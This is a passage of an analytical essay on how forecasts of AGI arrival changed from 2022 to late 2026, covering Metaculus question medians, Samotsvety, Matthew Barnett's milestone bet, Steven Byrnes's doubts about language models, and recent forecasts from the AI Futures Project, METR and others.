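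dsj, another commenter, thought the data too noisy to date the turn to a particular month, and noted that some forecasts from early 2022 were later than those from late 2021. The Decoder's figures support dsj. If the median was still mid-2057 about a year before the article, most of the fall came after the spring of 2022 began, when gwern's candidates were appearing. dsj suggested another possible cause, the growing attention to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

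Expectations also moved before the release in a forecast from outside Metaculus. On 21 January 2023, eight members of Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, met to estimate when AGI would arrive. They defined it as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts. On average they gave a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The average of their 50% dates was 2041, but two members with dates of 2050 and 2060 pulled it up. The median was 2038, which is the better figure to compare with a Metaculus median.

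A few months earlier, Samotsvety had given a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042. The group called the old numbers "a bit lower" than the new ones, but this understates the change, since the new forecast implies a chance of about half by the same date. Its members said they had spent more time thinking about AI and using the latest systems, and now relied less on sceptical estimates based on general statistical rules. They had also seen other people build new products on these systems, and Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI. None of this depended on GPT-4, which the public had not yet seen. Samotsvety's record came mostly from questions about politics and technology that resolved within a year, so it is little evidence of the group's skill at forecasting decades ahead.

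The most direct evidence of the release's effect on the forecasts is weak. In the thread under Robert_AIZI's post on GPT-4, hold_my_fish picked some Metaculus questions and read the values before and after the release from their graphs. Robert_AIZI counted four of six questions on which the community forecast had moved earlier. If each question had been equally likely to move either way, at least four of the six would have moved earlier about a third of the time. The questions were also related, so one group of excited forecasters could have moved several of them. GPT-4 may have made the forecast dates somewhat earlier, but this comparison cannot show that it did, and the release cannot explain a fall that began about a year before it.

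### Extending the line

Gabe M also fitted a straight line to the history of the strong AGI forecast. The expected date had been moving earlier by 5.5 years per calendar year, and if that continued, it would match the current date on 9 October 2025. At gwern's suggestion, Gabe M repeated the fit with only the forecasts from 2022 on. The expected date then moved earlier by 16 years per calendar year, and would match the current date on 31 October 2023 if that trend continued.

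The calculation is simple. Suppose the forecast date is g years away and falls by s years each year. After t years the forecast has fallen by st, while the present has moved forward by t. The two meet when t + st = g, or

t = g / (1 + s).

With g = 10 and s = 16, t is 10/17, or 0.59 years. Counting from 24 March 2023 gives late October 2023, which agrees with Gabe M's plot. But with s = 5.5, the same formula gives 1.54 years, or October 2024, a year before Gabe M's date. The dates differ because the forecast had first risen and then dropped, so the straight line fitted to the whole period did not pass through the actual forecast. To reach the present in October 2025 at that rate, the line must have been about 16.5 years ahead in March 2023, when the actual median was about ten years ahead.

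dsj warned that the choice of model could decide the conclusion in advance, and offered a different reading of the same graph. There had been one steep revision in early 2022, and since then the forecast had been roughly flat or had drifted down slowly. On that reading there was no continuing trend to extend. Later medians bear this out. The strong AGI date was October 2031 in spring 2023 and April 2030 in early 2025, so it moved about a year and a half in nearly two years.

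Even a real trend would not have justified the extrapolation. A consistent forecaster cannot expect to change their mind in a known direction. Suppose someone thinks that in a year they will put the chance of AGI by 2035 at either 40% or 80%, with equal likelihood. Their probability today should then be 60%, the average of the two. If it is 30%, they should raise it now, which would end the predictable drift. The drift is evidence that today's forecast is too late, but its slope does not show by how much. The slope measures how fast people were revising their opinions. Those revisions could stop at any date, and the median reaching the present would not mean that AGI had arrived.

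(Medians do drift later in a predictable way while nothing happens, because each year without AGI rules out some of the early dates. That is the opposite of the movement in Gabe M's graph.)

An anonymous commenter in the thread objected to the advice that anyone who updates should "update all the way". By that advice, people should have expected GPT-4 years earlier, since insiders had already seen what the technology could do. The commenter replied that, before the public could try these models, news about AGI had the same breathless tone as cryptocurrency scams, and people could tell GPT-4 from a disappointment like IBM's Watson only by using it. This is a fair defence of individuals who learned late. It also suggests how a community forecast can drift without anyone changing their mind. The weak AGI question grew from about 20 forecasters to 747, and newcomers persuaded by recent models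 could have moved the median to an earlier date.

### Whether the forecasts contradicted each other

Christopher King pointed to a third Metaculus question, on which the community predicted that superintelligence would arrive 42.6 months after weak AGI. By Leong's figures, strong AGI would arrive almost eight years after weak AGI. If a superintelligence must be at least as capable as a strong AGI, it could hardly arrive four years before one. Teerth Aloke attributed the mismatch to differences in the criteria. King replied that the criteria still implied a wait for superintelligence at least as long as the gap between the other two forecasts.

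King's reasoning would work if the forecasts were single dates, or averages. It fails for medians, because the median of a difference need not equal the difference between two medians. Imagine a forecaster who thinks three futures equally likely:

| | Weak AGI | Strong AGI | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2024 | 2026 | 2 years |
| Uneven | 2025 | 2033 | 8 years |
| Late start | 2031 | 2034 | 3 years |

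This person's median dates for weak and strong AGI, 2025 and 2033, are eight years apart, but their median wait is three years. If they also expect superintelligence as soon as strong AGI arrives, their three answers are consistent.

The example shows only that the Metaculus answers could be consistent. Nobody in the thread had evidence that forecasters held beliefs like those in the example, and different people had answered the different questions, so the medians did not have to be consistent. The mismatch has since narrowed. In late October 2025, the two AGI medians were 68 months apart, while the forecast wait for superintelligence was 32.8 months. A year later, the medians were 38 months apart and the forecast wait was 28.1 months.

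### The questions in late 2026

| | Weak AGI median | Strong AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Early 2025 | | April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

In October 2026 the median Metaculus forecast was 3 September 2027 for weak AGI and 8 November 2030 for strong AGI. The weak date was 20 months later than in spring 2023, when the median was January 2026. That month passed without the question resolving. This is consistent with the 2023 forecast, which gave later dates a 50% chance, but the weak criteria have taken longer to meet than forecasters expected. The strong date was 11 months earlier than in spring 2023. It moved later in 2025, then more than two years earlier between February and October 2026.

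The wording has also become easier to satisfy. Later versions of the weak question omit the limit on SAT exams in the training data. The strong question, as recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* in February 2026, no longer requires 75% in every MMLU subject, only the 90% average. The medians in the table therefore do not all refer to exactly the same test.

The Metaculus community put a quarter of its probability for weak AGI before 23 September 2026, a date already in the past. Some of this may come from forecasts that nobody has updated. But putting probability on past dates can also be reasonable, because the question resolves to the date when a system first became public, and an existing model might later be found to qualify.

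Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported a February 2026 post in which Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, counted three of the four weak criteria as met. He said GPT-3 had passed the Winograd test, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 the Turing test, which left only the Atari game. This count is generous, because the question requires a single system to meet all the criteria and Mollick credited three different ones. GPT-3 is also an odd choice for the Winograd test, since the much stronger GPT-4 scored below 90% on Winogrande. Newer models may well be able to do all three tasks, but someone would still have to demonstrate it.

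The Turing test is the hardest of the three to judge because the Loebner Prize no longer exists. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, written by hold_my_fish in May 2023, describes how the finals worked. Over four rounds of 25 minutes, each of four judges questioned a chatbot and a person, and a chatbot had to fool half the judges to win silver. The winner of the 2018 bronze medal fell far short of that. The organisers ran the contest once more, in 2019, without judges, and then ended it. hold_my_fish considered this the hardest of the four criteria because a judge who finds a weakness can keep pressing on it. A machine must also avoid answering questions that few people could, such as the exact population of Norway. At the time, Metaculus gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all the criteria by July 2024. hold_my_fish found that hard to imagine, partly because they thought GPT-5 was unlikely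 to be out by then. No system met the criteria by that date.

The criterion can still be met even though the prize has ended, because it requires a test "of the type" that would have won silver. Metaculus also has a general policy of replacing a defunct source with an equivalent one where it can. A separate question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), depended on the contest itself and resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. That same month, Johnson reported, researchers in San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people. This result settles the criterion only if those judges questioned the model about as hard as Loebner finalists' judges did.

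A developer's statement could also resolve the question, but only if it said that a system met the listed criteria, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. AI companies have little commercial reason to spend time teaching their models a 1980s video game. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI "I do think we're there" after the release of GPT-6 Astra, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man named a definition or a test.

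## Researchers who shortened their timelines and researchers who did not

The best-documented case of an individual changing their mind is Matthew Barnett, who had forecast the size of GPT-4's advance. He bet money against fast progress and later explained in public where he had gone wrong.

### The bet

In April 2022 a LessWrong post gave a chance of over 30% that AI systems would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years. Barnett and a fellow forecaster, Tamay Besiroglu, thought this was strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), they listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would happen by a deadline. Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 at even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger took a deadline of 1 January 2030 and risked $1,500 to win $500.

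Helm-Burger's bet made sense only for someone at least 75% sure that two milestones would be reached by 2030. Barnett, on the other side, needed a 25% chance of winning to break even, and said at the time that he would probably lose this bet. Readers objected that the bet hardly contradicted the post, since someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance has no obvious reason to be 75% sure of the milestones. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who held the post's view should think them much more likely than 30%.

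He was later surprised that so few people had accepted. One reader wondered whether people's real timelines were longer than they said. But the terms were poor even for someone with short timelines. Winning the 2030 bet would return 33% over almost eight years, less than 4% a year, and anyone who expected a catastrophe would have little use for the money afterwards.

### The seven milestones in hindsight

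In March 2023 Barnett reviewed the list and was shocked at how badly he had reasoned about almost every item. The table shows his comments alongside what had happened by the first deadline.

| Milestone | Barnett's retrospective | By 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% in every MMLU subject | Guessing already scores 25%, and the trend pointed past 90% within a few years | Not shown: averages were near 90%, but some subjects, notably virology, have many faulty questions |
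| A training run of over 10³⁰ operations, or on $1 billion of hardware at cloud prices | Computation was doubling every six months, and another 3.5 years of that would easily be enough | No run came near 10³⁰; the cost condition is unclear |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods | Met in 2024 |
| Over 80% on APPS competition programming, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass all the tests | No known result |
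| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | He had relied on an exaggerated account of the difficulty | Met in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably does the dishes at about human speed | Probably still right | Not met |
| Tesla's self-driving makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime, so the bar was lower than he had realised | Not shown: Tesla published no count of mistakes that drivers had prevented |

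OpenAI's o1 model scored about 95% on MATH in September 2024, and systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 olympiad. Those two milestones were enough to lose both bets, five months before the earlier one's deadline. A strict bettor could dispute the MATH result, because the terms excluded models that had trained on test questions and the problems had been online since 2021. The margin was also narrower than Barnett's self-criticism suggests, since five of the seven milestones were still unmet or undecided after almost four years.

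### How much GPT-4 changed Barnett's mind

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release, but he had given most of his reasons before he saw the model. He said he had not lost yet but very probably would, and that if he won, it would be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December.

Barnett's retrospective appears to date from 02:10 UTC on 14 March, some hours before OpenAI announced GPT-4. The text fits that date, because he argued from the trend that MMLU scores would pass 90% within a few years and did not mention GPT-4's own score, which would have been the obvious evidence.

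Barnett had also shortened his timelines three months earlier. In *Updating my AI timelines* (5 December 2022), he gave a median of 2047 for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world radically. His test was growth in world output of over 30% a year, or an event of comparable significance. He thought the most likely year was around 2035, but his median was much later because he allowed for regulation, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that he and others were fundamentally wrong about AI. Without such setbacks, he would have bet weakly on TAI before 2039.

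Barnett gave several reasons for the change:

- He no longer thought that long chains of reasoning, where one mistake can ruin the result, were a special barrier for language models.
- A forecasting model he had built gave a median of 2037, and he trusted it more than his intuition.
- He had underestimated how much companies might spend on training, perhaps $10 billion to $100 billion, and how far AI might speed up its own development.
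- Almost everyone else was moving to shorter timelines, which he counted as evidence even after allowing for a bandwagon effect.
- He now expected regulation to cause a delay of 3 to 10 years instead of 20.

The first reason came partly from using ChatGPT. But Barnett said that the chatbot had mostly shown him what GPT-3 could already do, because he had never been good at writing prompts for it. Something similar had happened in mid-2022, when Google's Minerva model did unexpectedly well on MATH. Barnett downloaded the problems, found that many were simple, and learned that the previous best score of 6.9% came from a version of the old GPT-2. He cut his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 one. In both cases he had learned how good existing models were, or how easy a test was, and neither told him much about the speed of progress. (The person he was debating thought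 he should shorten his timelines anyway, since the ability had been there all along and he had missed it.)

After conceding the bet, Barnett again gave 2047 as his median for transformative AI. GPT-4 may have determined when he conceded, but it had not changed his median.

### Whether losing the bet supported short timelines

A commenter argued that Barnett should go much further and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. The commenter reasoned that the bet had tested the claim that such AI was three to seven years away, and had not refuted it.

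This moves too quickly from "not refuted" to "true". How much the result supports short timelines depends on how likely it was under each view. Suppose someone gives the short-timelines view a 30% chance, and thinks two milestones by 2030 are 95% likely if it is right and 60% likely if it is wrong. When the two milestones happen, the chance should rise to

0.30 × 0.95 / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60) ≈ 0.40.

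The 2026 deadline was a better test, because people with long timelines had more reason to expect to win. If they thought there was a 40% chance of two milestones being met by then, the same calculation gives about 50%. These inputs are invented, but any reasonable ones give a moderate shift. In March 2023 the commenter had even less evidence, only Barnett's change of mind about some benchmarks.

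Which milestones were met is more informative than how many. In 2022 Barnett said he would be "genuinely baffled" if AGI could be imminent while AI still could not drive well, wash dishes or solve mathematical word problems. The original poster replied that driving and handling objects depend on modelling the physical world, while the danger would come from AI that was extremely good at software engineering. The poster thought the MMLU and APPS milestones were likely to be met and the two mathematical ones plausible. The mathematical milestones were met and the physical ones were not, which fits the poster's view better than Barnett's.

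Barnett answered that people used "AGI" to mean different things. Over the previous two years, his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025 for AI that scored very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 for AI that radically transformed human life. He could be much more impressed by the technology and still expect that transformation to take more than two decades, because regulation or war might delay the technology's effects. His position is consistent, but the 2047 date is less reassuring than it seems, because he also wrote that AI could be "highly competent, general, and dangerous" well before it made the economy grow by 30% a year.

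### Byrnes and the limits of language models

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AI safe, had a more basic disagreement with people who expected AGI soon. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (27 April 2023), he called himself an "LLM plateau-ist", someone who thinks LLMs will stop improving before they reach transformative AI (TAI). *Summaries of top forum posts (24th − 30th April 2023)*, a weekly digest, condensed his candidates for TAI to three: an LLM, something similar to LLMs or involving them, and a quite different algorithm. Byrnes gave low weight to the first two. He thought the most likely candidate was not a deep neural network at all, and suspected he was the only full-time researcher on AI catastrophe who thought so.

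Byrnes's main public reason was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. RL is central to how the brain works, and he had come to believe that an AI needed it to become dangerous. LLM developers had succeeded largely by giving up on RL, except at the end of training, when they used it to adjust a chatbot to people's ratings. Byrnes did not think that counted. He also pointed out that nobody could get AI to do flexible hierarchical planning well, that is, to break a large goal into smaller ones. Since the brain manages both, he concluded that researchers had yet to discover some important algorithms.

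Byrnes kept his other reasons private because, if he was right, publishing them might help someone build TAI sooner. He was fairly confident that TAI would not arrive in 2023 and thought it probably would not arrive in 2024, but he considered 10 or 20 years plenty of time for researchers to invent and scale up a new method.

When a commenter asked whether GPT-4 had surprised him, Byrnes said that he used it only for copyediting and had got little useful work out of it. He was more affected by seeing reasonable people with much more experience of LLMs conclude that GPT was close to a point of runaway progress. Because of them, he had begun the previous month to consider that LLMs might be powerful enough to overthrow humanity even if they were inferior to other algorithms. He thought this unlikely. In his theory, LLMs lacked something essential, and a better LLM was evidence against that only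 if it did something the theory ruled out.

The same commenter asked how well the plateau view had predicted GPT-4 and what it predicted for GPT-5. Byrnes acknowledged that his forecasting record was "basically nonexistent" and said he was not trying to convert anyone, which left the view without a test. Another commenter wanted him to separate three claims: that the current design would not reach AGI just by growing, that the same type of network would not do so if trained only to predict text, and that no language model of that type would. Someone could easily believe the first and reject the other two.

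Others accepted that LLMs would plateau but doubted that this would delay TAI by much. LLMs could help researchers write code and try out ideas, and one commenter imagined an automated process testing millions of ideas until it stumbled on the missing algorithm. Byrnes thought LLM assistants were useful, as existing programming tools are, but not "wildly more impactful".

In June 2026 he added a correction saying that he stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau". He wrote that LLMs might keep improving at some things while always remaining bad at others that TAI needs, just as chess engines get better every year but will never take over the world.

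Byrnes was right that RL would matter far more than it did in 2023. Reasoning models, beginning with o1, are LLMs that developers train with RL on problems whose answers a computer can check. But developers added RL to LLMs without having to replace them, which counts against a theory that treated the two as alternatives. In 2026 Byrnes said that the term "LLM" now included this kind of RL, and that he still expected such systems to fall short.

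The mathematical proofs of 2026 are harder to reconcile with what Byrnes wrote in 2023. Proving the Riemann hypothesis takes a lot of hierarchical planning, even with a mathematician involved. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196* (2026), reported that Anthropic had since used Claude to cut the Lean proof by 99.6%, to 76,000 lines. The best defence of Byrnes is that a computer can check a proof, so a model can learn mathematics from clear rewards, and many important tasks don't offer such rewards. His corrected view still fits the evidence, but mainly because it allows for almost any success short of TAI. He does make one testable prediction, that LLMs will always be worse than humans at the research needed to invent a new kind of AI. He guesses that a new kind is 5 to 25 years away, with wide uncertainty on both sides.

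Few of his colleagues agree. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) estimated that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance thought LLMs were on a smooth path to superintelligence.

### Hinton and Gietelink Oldenziel

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, reached the opposite conclusion by comparing LLMs with the brain. He left Google in May 2023 and told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He now predicted 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He thought GPT-4 knew far more than any person despite having far fewer connections than a brain, which suggested to him that its way of learning might be better.

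Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher sceptical that scaling LLMs would lead to AGI, wrote about a year after GPT-4's release that his timelines were lengthening. He said that developments implied by people with very short timelines had not appeared, and that progress had followed the known relationship between computation, data and performance without exceeding it. He called programs that set GPT-4 to work on its own "curiously bad" and thought that having models write out their reasoning did not help much. A reader replied that in the original experiments this had raised a Google model's score on school mathematics problems from 18% to 57%.

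The reader had the stronger argument in that exchange, because a year without a breakthrough was weak evidence that the next one was far away. OpenAI released o1 about six months later, and its gains came from training a model to reason in writing before it answered. Gietelink Oldenziel had allowed for such a surprise, since he thought that perhaps one obstacle to superintelligence remained and that someone might remove it at any time.

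### Where individual forecasts stood in late 2026

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) relied most on a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group calculated from this that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

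A surprise that large is a good reason to revise a forecast, but the new forecast depends heavily on a rough estimate for one company. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Its simpler extrapolations, some of which used Anthropic's own figures or workers' reports of their productivity, gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. METR's estimate is also evidence against Byrnes's comparison of LLMs with ordinary programming tools, though he could answer that it measures how fast LLMs are improving, not how soon someone will invent their successor.

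Other people moved in the same direction. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind after watching AI's progress in fields where computers can check the answers (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of these changes but thought many people were only now accounting for evidence they should have used months before. *Paul Christiano* (2026), Patel's interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, gave Christiano's forecast. The sceptical end of the table comes from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate Patel hosted between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil.

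| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that could replace a company's entire research staff | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |
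| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The 13-year gap between 2027 and 2040 overstates the disagreement, because the two dates refer to different milestones. An AI that could replace a company's researchers would still have to spread through the economy and do physical work before everything was automated. Barnett had made the same distinction between capability and economic effect in 2023. On the one question that Erdil and Kokotajlo both answered, their probabilities differed by a factor of about two and a half or more. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that society needed a plan at either probability. For 2027, Erdil expected robots that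 could fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that could beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop.
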